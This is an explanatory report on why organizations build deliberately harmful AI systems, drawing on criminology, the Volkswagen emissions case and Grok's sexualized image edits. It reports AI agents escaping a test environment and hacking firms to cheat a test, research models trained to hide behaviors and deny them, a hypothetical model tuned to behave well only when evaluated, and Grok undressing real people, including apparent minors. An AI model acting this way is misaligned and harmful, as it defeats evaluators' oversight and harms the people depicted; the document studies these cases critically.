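# Organizational Conditions Behind Deliberately Harmful AI Systems

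## What a deliberately harmful AI system is and how criminologists explain deliberate wrongdoing by firms

Much of the research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems deals with unintended harm, such as false answers, biased decisions, and models that learn the wrong goal. A smaller body of work deals with systems that people deliberately made harmful. For example, the owners of "nudification" apps sell the ability to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude image without that person's consent. A European Union ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, as NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

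An AI system is deliberately harmful if people gave it a harmful function or a hidden behavior while knowing of the harm and intending or accepting it. Software that its owners advertise for abuse clearly meets this definition. Cases inside ordinary firms are harder to judge because many people work on a product, few of them see all of it, and the evidence of who knew what is in internal messages. Criminologists have studied this kind of problem in older industries since the 1940s, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

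### Accident, negligence, misuse and knowing acceptance

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified dangerous systems by when they become dangerous (before or after release) and by the cause, which can be deliberate design, a mistake, the surroundings (a hardware fault, for instance), or changes that a system makes to itself. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that collects other researchers' lists of AI risks, used this scheme as the starting framework for its own classification of causes. Yampolskiy also argued that deliberate design is the most dangerous of these pathways, since a builder who wants harm can include every other kind of fault as well. His argument concerns how bad such systems could be, not how common they are.

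Ordinary errors lie furthest from deliberate harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places hallucinations, where a model accidentally supplies false information, at the mild end of its spectrum. Accidents can be far more serious. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm in order to cheat on the test. Slabe wants criminal liability for harm of this sort because it was preventable. That accuses the developer of negligence in failing to contain the agents, not of building them to attack Hugging Face.

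Misuse by customers is a different case because the intent is the user's rather than the developer's. *The AI risk repository* classifies the use of a general-purpose language model to write fake news for political gain as a danger that arises after release, separate from systems that were dangerous by design.

Knowing acceptance of harm is a borderline case. Suppose a company sells a general photo editor, and its testers find that the editor will undress people in photographs on request. Management reads the test report and releases the product without a filter, because a filter would slow growth. Nobody in the company set out to make abuse images, but the editor still meets the definition because management knew it would make them. If nobody had run the test, the same release would have been negligence.

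Legislators draw the line in different places. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which created the nudification ban, covers systems intended to produce the forbidden images. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome," as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The photo editor falls under this second test. So would an editor from a careless firm that never checked, because the test depends on what a provider could have foreseen. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

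Texas chose a narrower rule. Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) has forbidden anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful deepfakes. That wording probably would not cover a photo editor with many lawful uses. Criminal liability for accomplices is also limited. According to an analysis in Just Security, a person must deliberately participate to be liable, and knowledge or passive involvement is not enough. A system can therefore meet the definition of a deliberately harmful AI system without anyone having committed a crime.

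In some cases, no single person has the whole intention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a company whose senior leaders do not intend a crime while the company as a whole builds a product that makes crime easier. It points to an Australian legal idea, "systems intentionality", under which a court could infer a company's intent from how it works and what it releases. The idea would suit firms where knowledge is spread across many people, but it risks treating poor coordination as deliberate harm. Evidence that identifiable people knew of the harm is therefore a safer basis for calling it deliberate.

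### Four situations, by who decides

Who made the decision matters more than which technology they used, because it determines who else had to be persuaded, paid or kept from knowing about it.

| Who decides | Whom the harm is meant to serve | Nearest category in criminology |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's leadership | The firm | Corporate crime |
| An inner circle | The firm, or the circle at the firm's expense | Corporate or occupational crime |
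| A lone insider | The insider's own ends | Occupational crime |
| A state | The government, often with a return for the firm | State-corporate crime, if any law forbids the act |

Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, define corporate crime as illegal acts by companies or their officials "undertaken mainly to benefit the company". The definition covers breaches of civil and regulatory law as well as criminal law. This breadth dates back to the sociologist Edwin Sutherland, who argued in the 1940s that business offenders seldom appear in crime statistics because they can influence how the law treats them. Some criminologists still dispute this broad definition, but it is more practical for AI because much of the relevant law is regulatory and new.

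Occupational crime is crime that people commit through their jobs for their own ends, often against their employer. Security researchers use "insider" to mean someone with authorized access who uses it to cause harm. Criminologists usually attribute occupational crime to money, but a programmer who sabotages a model may act from a grudge or political conviction. Access need not depend on rank. For example, Yampolskiy's list of possible saboteurs during development includes a janitor as well as programmers and testers.

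It can be hard to establish whom an act was meant to benefit. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose hidden bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €4.9 billion, said that he had made the trades for the bank's sake. French courts still found him guilty of forgery, breach of trust and using computers without authorization. It can also be unclear whom an inner circle serves, meaning a small group inside an organization that builds or hides something the rest do not know about. The group's conduct is corporate crime if it hides a harmful function to raise the company's sales, but the company is among the victims if the group does so to take its money or gain control over its models. Either way, the group depends on compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that few people can see its whole purpose. Firms also compartmentalize for honest reasons such as trade secrecy.

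State-directed projects are those that a government orders, secretly owns, or obtains by pressure or purchase. The word "crime" fits them least well, because a government can authorize its own conduct. Criminologists who study state-corporate crime treat the harm as a joint product of political and economic power. Karstedt and colleagues, as summarized by Simpson and van Rooij, examined 205 instances of corporate involvement in atrocity crimes across 36 countries and found complicity between companies and state bodies in most of them. AI adds a difficulty that Yampolskiy raised in 2015 and nobody has settled, which is how to distinguish a malevolent system from a merely more effective weapon.

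### Where harm can enter a system

An AI system can become harmful at any of several points in its development. A language model first learns from a very large body of text, its training data, and CSIS explains that it picks up human habits from this text, including cheating and deception. Someone can make this worse by deliberately supplying unsafe data. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples, with feedback that pushes it toward the answers the developer prefers, which can be bad ones. Either kind of training can also leave a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under conditions its maker chose.

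Other choices leave the trained model unchanged. A developer can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it, and so alter the model's behavior for everyone who uses that product. A developer can also build a harmful service around a model, as the owners of a nudification site do, even if the image model it runs on is much like any other. Finally, a developer can remove safeguards or never install them. The EU regulation lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on reports.

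The number of people involved probably depends on where the harm is introduced. A company can hardly sell a harmful feature without designers, marketers and managers seeing it, so harm of that kind suggests a decision, or at least tolerance, near the top. A change to a system prompt may need only one person with the right access. Harm introduced through training data or fine-tuning falls in between, and is the hardest for outsiders to see. These tendencies depend on how a given firm controls access.

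### Harmful models built for research

Some of the people who build harmful models on purpose are safety researchers. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 case for this work by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, argues that a model that deceives well will evade the tests meant to catch it, so researchers cannot learn about deception by waiting to find it. They need models that they know are deceptive because they made them that way. They can then study what causes the failure, check whether a safety technique detects or removes it, and show policymakers firmer evidence than a philosophical argument. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) had compared people who study malevolent AI to doctors who study how diseases spread.

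For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, which ranged from flattery to secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. An automated investigator then examined each model and was allowed ten guesses. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might well do better. Still, the result gives auditors a reason to look at the organization as well as the model, because examining the model alone often missed the hidden behavior even when the investigator was told there was one.

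This research differs from wrongdoing in three ways: the researchers disclose what they built, they contain it, and someone with authority over them approves it. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, training data and methods. On approval, Evan Hubinger, who works on model organisms at Anthropic, said in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that the team also stress-tests the company's safeguards, and that its report went to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release of Claude 3. Unlike disclosure and approval, containment can fail even when researchers mean well, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped. Yampolskiy had foreseen a variant in which outsiders free a dangerous system that its makers meant to keep in the laboratory.

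The conditions can also conflict, since fully disclosing a dangerous model undoes its containment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what to withhold. No such rule currently binds the field. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is small and Navaie alone coded it, but the finding suggests that outsiders mostly take researchers' word for what they have done.

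The law allows some such work. In Texas, a defendant is not liable for a violation it discovers through adversarial testing, and the state cannot seek a civil penalty over an undeployed system. Where national law provides a defense, the EU regulation allows testing whether a system can produce child abuse images.

### Four explanations from criminology

Criminologists have several explanations for why people in legitimate businesses deliberately cause harm. They developed them by studying fraud, pollution and unsafe products, well before AI firms existed.

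Strain is the gap between the goals people are held to and their legitimate means of reaching them. Simpson and van Rooij list market pressure and blocked opportunities among its sources, and note that it can affect whole companies as well as individuals within them. At the US bank Wells Fargo, for example, employees facing steep sales quotas and the threat of dismissal opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized. The case also shows why corporate and occupational crime can be hard to separate, because staff acted to keep their jobs and earn bonuses, but under targets the bank had set. Strain explains a motive, but many people under pressure stay honest.

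Opportunity theories assume a motive and focus on what stands in its way. They hold that wrongdoing becomes likely when someone willing to offend meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone whose attention makes the act harder or riskier. An engineer who can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt without a second person's approval is working without a guardian. Regulators, auditors, colleagues, competitors and customers can all act as guardians. According to work by Gibbs and colleagues that Simpson and van Rooij describe, whether they do depends on what they stand to lose, whether they think they are able to, and how close they feel to the victims.

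A compliance program meant to act as a guardian may prevent very little wrongdoing. Simpson and van Rooij also report a study by Huang of US sentencing data from 2011 to 2023, which found modest evidence that companies with compliance programs receive fewer convictions and shorter probation. A firm therefore has a reason to set up such a program whether or not it prevents wrongdoing.

Normalization of deviance is the process by which repeated rule-breaking without visible consequences comes to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA had kept flying shuttles with known damage to the rocket seals because earlier flights had returned safely. Nobody at NASA wanted the crew to die, so this was not deliberate harm, but the idea describes how people gradually come to accept rule-breaking knowingly as they tolerate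 one exception after another. The process can continue after the people involved have left. Van Wingerde and colleagues, in another study that Simpson and van Rooij summarize, followed a Dutch steelworks and a fluorochemical plant over six decades and found that dealings between the companies and their regulators helped pollution to emerge, become normal and persist. Recurring patterns included regulators who knew less than the firms, rules that the two sides had designed together, and economic dependence on the polluter.

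Neutralization is a justification that lets people do what they otherwise believe is wrong. Gresham Sykes and David Matza introduced the idea in 1957 to explain how young offenders who shared ordinary values could still break the law. A developer who helps build an abusive tool, for example, might reason that a competitor would release the same thing next month anyway. Investigators usually hear the justification after the wrongdoing has come out, when it may be an excuse that had no part in the decision, so messages written at the time are better evidence of why people acted.

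### An early statement of the conditions

The first attempt to say what conditions would favor a deliberately malevolent AI came from outside criminology. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, observed that hundreds of papers discussed how to make AI safe, but that none, to their knowledge, discussed how someone might make it malevolent. They followed the computer security practice of publishing attacks so that others can build defenses, but left out any detail that would help an attacker exploit a weakness defenders could not quickly fix.

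Their list of possible builders includes militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers who create a dangerous system to justify their own funding. They focus mostly on two conditions. The first is the absence of an oversight board of experts to review research proposals before work begins. They expect anyone with bad intentions to resist such a board, perhaps by spreading doubt about the danger, as happened with climate science. The second is secrecy, above all closed source code, which lets a group hide its work by invoking copyright, trade secrets or national security.

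In criminological terms, both conditions concern opportunity and missing guardians. Strain, normalization and neutralization play little part, because the builders in the paper's scenarios mostly want harm or domination from the start. The paper offers arguments but no case studies. It also expresses doubt about part of its own remedy, because open code lets more people find faults but also lets less skilled people turn a safe product into a dangerous one. It expresses hope about OpenAI, then a newly announced non-profit with pledges of over $1 billion and a promise to work free of any need for financial return.

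## Volkswagen: engineers under pressure write software that recognizes the test

The engineers at the German carmaker Volkswagen who wrote software to cheat on emissions tests wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States and accepted extra air pollution to do so. Unlike the builders whom Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined, they did not set out to do harm. Although their software was not an AI system, it is one of the best-documented cases of a large firm building something that performed well when tested and badly the rest of the time.

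### From a sales target to a defeat device

In the early 1990s Volkswagen was barely breaking even and struggling in the American market. Under its chief executives Ferdinand Piëch and later Martin Winterkorn, the company set out to become the world's largest carmaker by 2018. Winterkorn wanted to raise production from six million cars to ten million in ten years. To overtake Toyota and General Motors, Volkswagen had to succeed in the United States, and Winterkorn bet on "clean diesel" and a new engine, the EA 189. *Toxic Corporate Culture* (Van Rooij and Fine, 2018) takes this history mainly from a book by Jack Ewing, a journalist at The New York Times.

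Diesel engines burn fuel at high temperatures, which produces nitrogen oxides, a group of toxic gases. The US limited these emissions to about 44 milligrams per kilometer. Even Euro 6, a European standard that came into force years later, allowed 80. Volkswagen could have met the US limit with a system from its rival Daimler that sprayed urea into the exhaust to break the gases down. The system would have added about $350 to each car's cost, and its urea tank would have taken up luggage space and needed frequent refills.

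A cheaper device, the lean NOx trap, needed no tank. But it depended on feeding exhaust gas back into the engine, which produced more fine particles and wore out the soot filter sooner. US law requires emissions controls to last as long as the car does, so the cheaper device didn't solve the problem either if it ran all the time.

Volkswagen could also have lowered its sales target or postponed the American launch. According to van Rooij and Fine, its engine specialists had still not seriously considered changing the targets by late 2007. They adopted the nitrogen oxide trap and added a "defeat device", software that fully switched on the emissions controls only when it detected a test. A car's computer can easily detect a laboratory test because the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. On the road, the software cut back the controls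 to spare the soot filter, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the laboratory level.

The engineers had earlier examples to copy. Volkswagen had settled a case with the US Environmental Protection Agency over a cheating device in the 1970s. From 1999, software in some engines made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had switched off a polluting noise-control function whenever it detected a test. Ewing describes a meeting at which 15 engineers, including the head of engine development, debated doing something similar for the American diesel. Some warned that it would break the law. Others answered that many carmakers did it and that Volkswagen had to do the same to keep up. They had some grounds for saying so, since several makers of diesel trucks, including Caterpillar and Volvo, had agreed to a $1 billion settlement over similar devices in 1998. The argument is a neutralization,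 and if Ewing's reconstruction is right, the engineers made it before the decision, not as an excuse afterward.

The main points are supported by a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. According to the statement, engineers took their objections to the device to a supervisor in the fall of 2006. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. So the warnings reached someone with the power to stop the project. The statement identifies supervisors only by letters, and it binds the company that signed it, not the individuals it describes.

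The software then spread through Volkswagen's ordinary cost-saving policy of sharing parts across as many models as possible, so a decision about one engine affected about 11 million cars. Engineers also had to carry the deception through each redesign. The law professor J.S. Nelson, in *Fumigating the Criminal Bug* (2016), counts at least three different defeat devices over ten years, which people at Volkswagen had to coordinate with an outside supplier of software and on-board computers.

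### The cover-up

Researchers at West Virginia University measured the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2014, and California's regulator confirmed it. Volkswagen stalled and questioned their methods. It also recalled cars and used the recall to install a better version of the defeat device. According to the statement of facts, the new version also used the angle of the steering wheel to detect whether someone was really driving the car. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, when California threatened to block sales of the next year's models. By then, according to the same statement, about 40 employees had deleted documents because they expected an order to preserve them.

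Eric Schneiderman, then attorney general of New York, alleged that Volkswagen's senior engineers and executives had been studying the penalties in other companies' cases since 2006 and had concluded that the firm could survive similar penalties. If this is true, they knowingly treated the legal risk as a business expense and badly underestimated it. Volkswagen went on to pay more than $20 billion in fines and compensation in the United States, according to *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026), an overview of the trials in the German regional newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

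### What the courts have decided

In May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that the manipulation cost drivers €2.1 billion. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison. Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months.

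The other two men received suspended sentences. The most senior defendant, who had sat on the Volkswagen brand's management board as head of development, got the shortest sentence of the four, one year and three months. A former department head got one year and ten months. He had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to US authorities, according to a trial report on the German stock-market page *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*.

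The four men regard themselves as scapegoats and have appealed the verdicts, and no decision is in sight, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (2026). The trial left much doubt about who knew what and when. A report on *Volkswagen Vz Aktie* described the evidence on this point as one person's word against another's, and noted that engineers accused of proposing the device said they had voiced concerns. Prosecutors in Braunschweig have opened 34 cases over alleged false testimony.

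No court has ruled on the chief executive, Winterkorn, who denies any criminal responsibility. His trial began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. The court has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial.

The fifth and probably last large trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six former executives and employees, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars. Four trials are now running in parallel, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, and all of these defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors dropped the cases against eight other suspects in return for payment. One of them, a former head of Volkswagen's American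 business, reportedly paid €48,500.

### Structures, values and practices

Convictions establish what particular people did, but not why so many colleagues went along. Van Rooij and Fine try to answer the second question with a method they call forensic ethnography. They build on the work of the management scholar Edgar Schein, who held that an organization's culture includes visible things such as rules and buildings, the values that members profess, and assumptions they no longer notice. For the study of wrongdoing, van Rooij and Fine look at three levels:

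| Level | What an investigator looks at | What they found at Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | Rules, targets, incentives, hierarchy | A sales target that may have been impossible to meet honestly; decisions that had to go up to the top |
| Values | Shared beliefs about what one ought to do | A norm that targets must be met and that dissent is unwelcome |
| Practices | What people in fact do | Earlier defeat devices, which the company tolerated, paying a fine when caught |

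At each level, van Rooij and Fine ask how a norm leads to violations. Some norms directly oppose the law. Others make violations easier by providing opportunities or excuses, or make compliance harder by putting employees under strain or leaving them without support. A company can also say one thing and do another. They cite field experiments in which Keizer and colleagues put up signs forbidding littering or bicycle parking. Where people were already visibly breaking the rule, the signs reduced compliance. An ethics code that everyone can see being ignored may therefore do more harm than having no code.

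The evidence on values at Volkswagen comes largely from how leaders treated bad news. Winterkorn used a regular Tuesday meeting to criticize executives in front of their peers for missing targets, and some managers learned from the business press that they had lost their jobs. He and Piëch often fired executives they did not like. A former trainee told Ewing that the company was "like North Korea without the labor camps". None of this was an instruction to cheat, but such treatment made it very hard for an engineer to take the obvious alternative and report that nobody could build the promised engine at the promised price.

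Van Rooij and Fine also studied the oil company BP and the bank Wells Fargo. Unlike Volkswagen, both had split themselves into largely autonomous units, yet their leaders ignored warnings from below in much the same way. Van Rooij and Fine conclude that it matters whether unwelcome information can travel upward, not how centralized a firm is. They doubt that replacing a chief executive or changing a bonus scheme is enough to repair such a culture, and they recommend focusing less on blame and more on honesty and openness.

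Van Rooij and Fine chose three companies that had already had scandals and did not compare them with similar companies that had none, so they cannot show how many harsh, ambitious firms stay within the law. They describe their work as illustrating existing theories, not testing them. They relied on journalism, court records and internal reports, and acknowledge that such sources do not reveal the assumptions people hold unconsciously. Their framework is most useful for deciding where to look in an investigation.

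### Can a goal by itself cause cheating?

An experiment can separate the effect of a target from everything else going on in a company, which case studies cannot do. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had participants make words out of sets of seven letters over seven rounds. They told one group to do its best, gave a second group a goal of nine words per round, and gave a third group the same goal with a cash payment for each round in which a participant reached it. Participants then checked their own work and reported their own scores, so they could lie, but the researchers could still compare the reports with what each person had written.

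Participants who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than those who had only tried to do their best. This was true whether or not money was at stake. The effect was particularly strong among those who had just missed the goal.

Because the researchers decided who got a goal, the difference between the groups is good evidence that goals can cause dishonesty, even without a bonus. It is less certain how far this finding applies to a carmaker. The participants worked alone for a short time, and their lies harmed nobody except the experimenters. Volkswagen's engineers acted as a group over several years, broke environmental law, and had time to reconsider. Employees can face far more pressure than players of a word game because their careers are at stake, but a company also has lawyers, auditors and colleagues who might object. The experiment therefore makes the strain explanation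 more credible, but it does not show how often a demanding target will produce fraud in a firm, or how large such a fraud would be.

### Four rival explanations

Volkswagen at first blamed a small group of engineers, but the people convicted in 2025 ranged from a department head to a member of the brand's management board. A handful of engineers also could hardly have kept several devices working through ten years of redesigns without help from their superiors. Schneiderman, a state official who was pursuing the company, claimed that "hundreds of very high-level executives and engineers" knew, but no court has found anything so broad.

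Authoritarian leadership does more to explain why engineers who had doubts did not insist on them and why nobody renegotiated the target. It cannot be the whole explanation, because companies with quite different leaders also cheated. The truck makers did so in the 1990s, and Nelson notes that the Japanese carmaker Mitsubishi admitted to cheating on tests for 25 years.

Nelson attributes the scheme to middle management. In Nelson's account, top executives demanded results and deliberately avoided asking how their subordinates achieved them, so that they could later deny knowledge. Middle managers stayed long enough and ranked high enough to run the scheme and hide it, and they could do so because the law seldom held people at their level personally responsible. Three of the four men convicted in 2025 match this description: the department head and the former heads of diesel-engine development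 and drive electronics. All three ranked below the fourth, a former member of the brand's management board. But Winterkorn, an engineer, had a reputation for intervening in small technical decisions, down to the interior color of cars for motor shows, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of not asking about methods. Nelson wrote in 2016, and the verdicts since then show that German prosecutors can get middle managers convicted, though only after ten years and subject to appeal.

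Weak regulation, the remaining possible cause, contributed at most indirectly, since Volkswagen needed the device to get past the strict American limit. In Europe, carmakers did much of the testing themselves or paid private firms to do it, and they could seek approval in whichever member state suited them. European law had banned defeat devices since 2007 but left the exceptions vague. US law banned them explicitly, and US regulators retested cars more often. The lax European rules may have let engineers get used to treating a test as something to pass on paper, a habit they then took to the US, where it was plainly illegal.

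The evidence favors a combination of three of these explanations. Leaders set a target and punished bad news, middle managers had the motive and the means to meet the target dishonestly, and those managers had learned from years of mild consequences that the risk was small. How much each contributed is still uncertain, mainly because no court has established what the company's top executives knew.

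### A model that behaves well only when tested

An AI developer could face a similar choice. Suppose a large customer will buy a language model only if it passes a safety evaluation, and the model fails. Fixing it properly would delay the release by three months and make the model refuse more of the requests users like to make, and a competitor is about to launch. Staff could train the model to be careful when a request looks like part of the evaluation. Or they could leave the model unchanged and give evaluators a stricter system prompt than everyone else. In either case, the evaluation result would not reflect how the product behaves for ordinary customers.

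AI developers face incentives closely resembling Volkswagen's. Full emissions control wore out the soot filter, and full safeguards make a model somewhat less appealing. In both cases, buyers can easily notice the drawbacks of the protection but not its absence. Developers also do much of their own safety testing, as European carmakers did.

The parallel fails on intent. An engine computer can recognize an emissions test only if someone programs it to, so finding that code in the software was strong evidence that someone had meant to cheat. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone wanting it to. Its training text includes descriptions of AI evaluations, and its training tasks often look artificial in the same way that tests do. Models' written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a task appears to be a test. A difference between a model's behavior in evaluations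 and in real use is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the developer planned it.

Evidence of a plan would have to come from the organization. It could include training examples that someone chose to match a known evaluation, settings that apply only to evaluators' accounts, or messages about either. Intent can also arise later, if staff discover that a model has accidentally learned to behave better in tests and managers knowingly accept the deception by publishing the test results without disclosing this.

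Investigators of an AI system may also have less evidence than those who examined Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's software was in millions of vehicles that anyone could buy, drive and take apart. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the configuration as soon as an evaluation ends. Unless the developer keeps reliable records of which version it served to whom, outsiders may be unable to reconstruct what the evaluators saw.

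## Grok's image editing: a harm that staff reportedly warned of

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases apparently children, into sexualized images. Elon Musk had founded Grok's developer, xAI, in 2023 and built the chatbot into X, which he bought in 2022. Grok produced the images in public, in reply to requests that anyone could read, whereas Volkswagen's engineers kept their software hidden for years. Outsiders could count the images within weeks, but it is much harder to find out who at xAI and X expected them, because most public information about this comes from unnamed former employees.

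### A push for popularity

The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Musk and the two companies did not answer their detailed questions.

In 2025, Grok usually ranked dozens of places below OpenAI's ChatGPT in the app stores. Musk left his government post in May and was then constantly at xAI's offices. According to two unnamed people, in meeting after meeting he promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Anything that held a user's attention counted as success by this measure.

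Documents support part of what the employees say about sexual content. That spring, xAI asked its human data team, whose labeling helps train Grok, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and violent material. The reporters obtained a copy and also verified code from Grok's website containing the instructions for Ani, an anime-style companion that xAI released weeks after Musk's return. Ani was to be possessive and jealous, expect the user's "undivided adoration" and be ready for explicit talk. xAI has blamed unauthorized edits for some other changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, but it chose to release the companions.

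Other changes are known only from people's recollections. Three unnamed people said that xAI had once told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's data, so that the model would not learn to produce it. Two said that this had changed by the summer. One person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was now fine to label AI-made nudes. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one employee's impression, but if it is roughly right, people at xAI had seen Grok undress people on request for at least half a year before the surge.

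A company may lawfully sell erotic conversation to adults. The danger came from combining a model trained on sexual material with a tool that could edit a photograph of anyone.

### Warnings and a thin safety staff

Two of the people Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed said that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Courts can obtain messages, so this claim is easier to test than most of the others.

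The teams had good reason to worry, because X mostly caught child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known ones, and a newly generated image matches nothing in the database. The problem was also known outside the company by June 2025, when a post on X about Grok's undressing of real women drew more than 27 million views.

It was less clear who should act on a warning. Two people said that X's safety staff struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. Gold reported for CNN in January 2026 (*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*) that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. One of Gold's unnamed sources said that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk about Grok's inappropriate content. Another said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and that he objected to restrictions on Grok's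 image and video generator at a meeting a few weeks before the surge. If that is accurate, staff at xAI had the same reason to keep quiet as managers at Volkswagen, who could see how Winterkorn received bad news.

xAI's AI safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team's size is the most quoted number in the case, and it too comes from two unnamed people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes the figure to internal documents, but the Post's report does not. The team was also responsible for preventing major harms, such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons, so its size is weak evidence of how many people were checking image edits.

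A small group of senior staff were responsible for other key safety work, and three of them publicly announced around early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team on the safety of Grok's later training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led training on the model's personality and behavior. Neither news report gives their reasons, so the departures are not evidence of a protest. In November, X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a report in The Information that Gold cites.

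In December, xAI gave its image-editing tools their largest audience by merging them into X, where everyone with an account could use them. In the same weeks, the companies lost several of what opportunity theory calls guardians.

### The surge and the counts

In late December, users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask for an edited version. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that the trend may have begun with adult-content creators who sexualized pictures of themselves as marketing. Others almost immediately made the same requests about women who did not appear to have consented. Musk reposted images of himself and of Bill Gates in bikinis.

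Two non-profits tried to measure what followed. Gold reports the results of AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms, and Siddiqui and colleagues report those of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Analysis of more than 20,000 randomly chosen images and 50,000 user requests | Estimate for all of Grok's images on X, based on a random sample of 20,000 |
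| Sexualized images | 53% of the images of people showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini; 81% of these people appeared to be women | About 3 million |
| Young people | 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger | About 23,000 sexualized images that appeared to show children |

The two results for young people measure different things. The 2% figure includes people who looked 18, whether or not the image was sexualized. The estimate of 23,000 covers only sexualized images and is extrapolated from about 100 in the sample. Sampling error alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction, and judging a person's age from a synthetic picture adds more uncertainty. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the number is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it is based on how old people looked, not on a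 legal finding.

The figure of 3 million is an estimate of images, not victims, because some people had asked for sexualized images of themselves and others appeared in many pictures. Even if either estimate were far too high, the number of images would still be very large. AI Forensics also found that Grok complied with requests to put minors in erotic positions, with sexual fluids on their bodies.

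### What Musk and the companies said and did

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. On 1 January, an xAI employee told a user who had complained that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. Two days later, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account added that the company removed such material, suspended accounts permanently and worked with the police. To CNN's questions, xAI sent only its automatic reply to the press, "Legacy Media Lies".

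On 2 January, Grok responded to users' prompts with a post that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". Some people quoted the post, but because it was generated by the model, it is not a company statement and is not evidence of what managers knew.

Later in January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok refused to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts led to something unexpected, the company fixed the bug immediately. Much of the evidence concerns people in underwear or bikinis, so Musk could be right about nudity even if the count of sexualized children is also accurate. Hacking is a poor description of most of the requests, which openly asked for a bikini.

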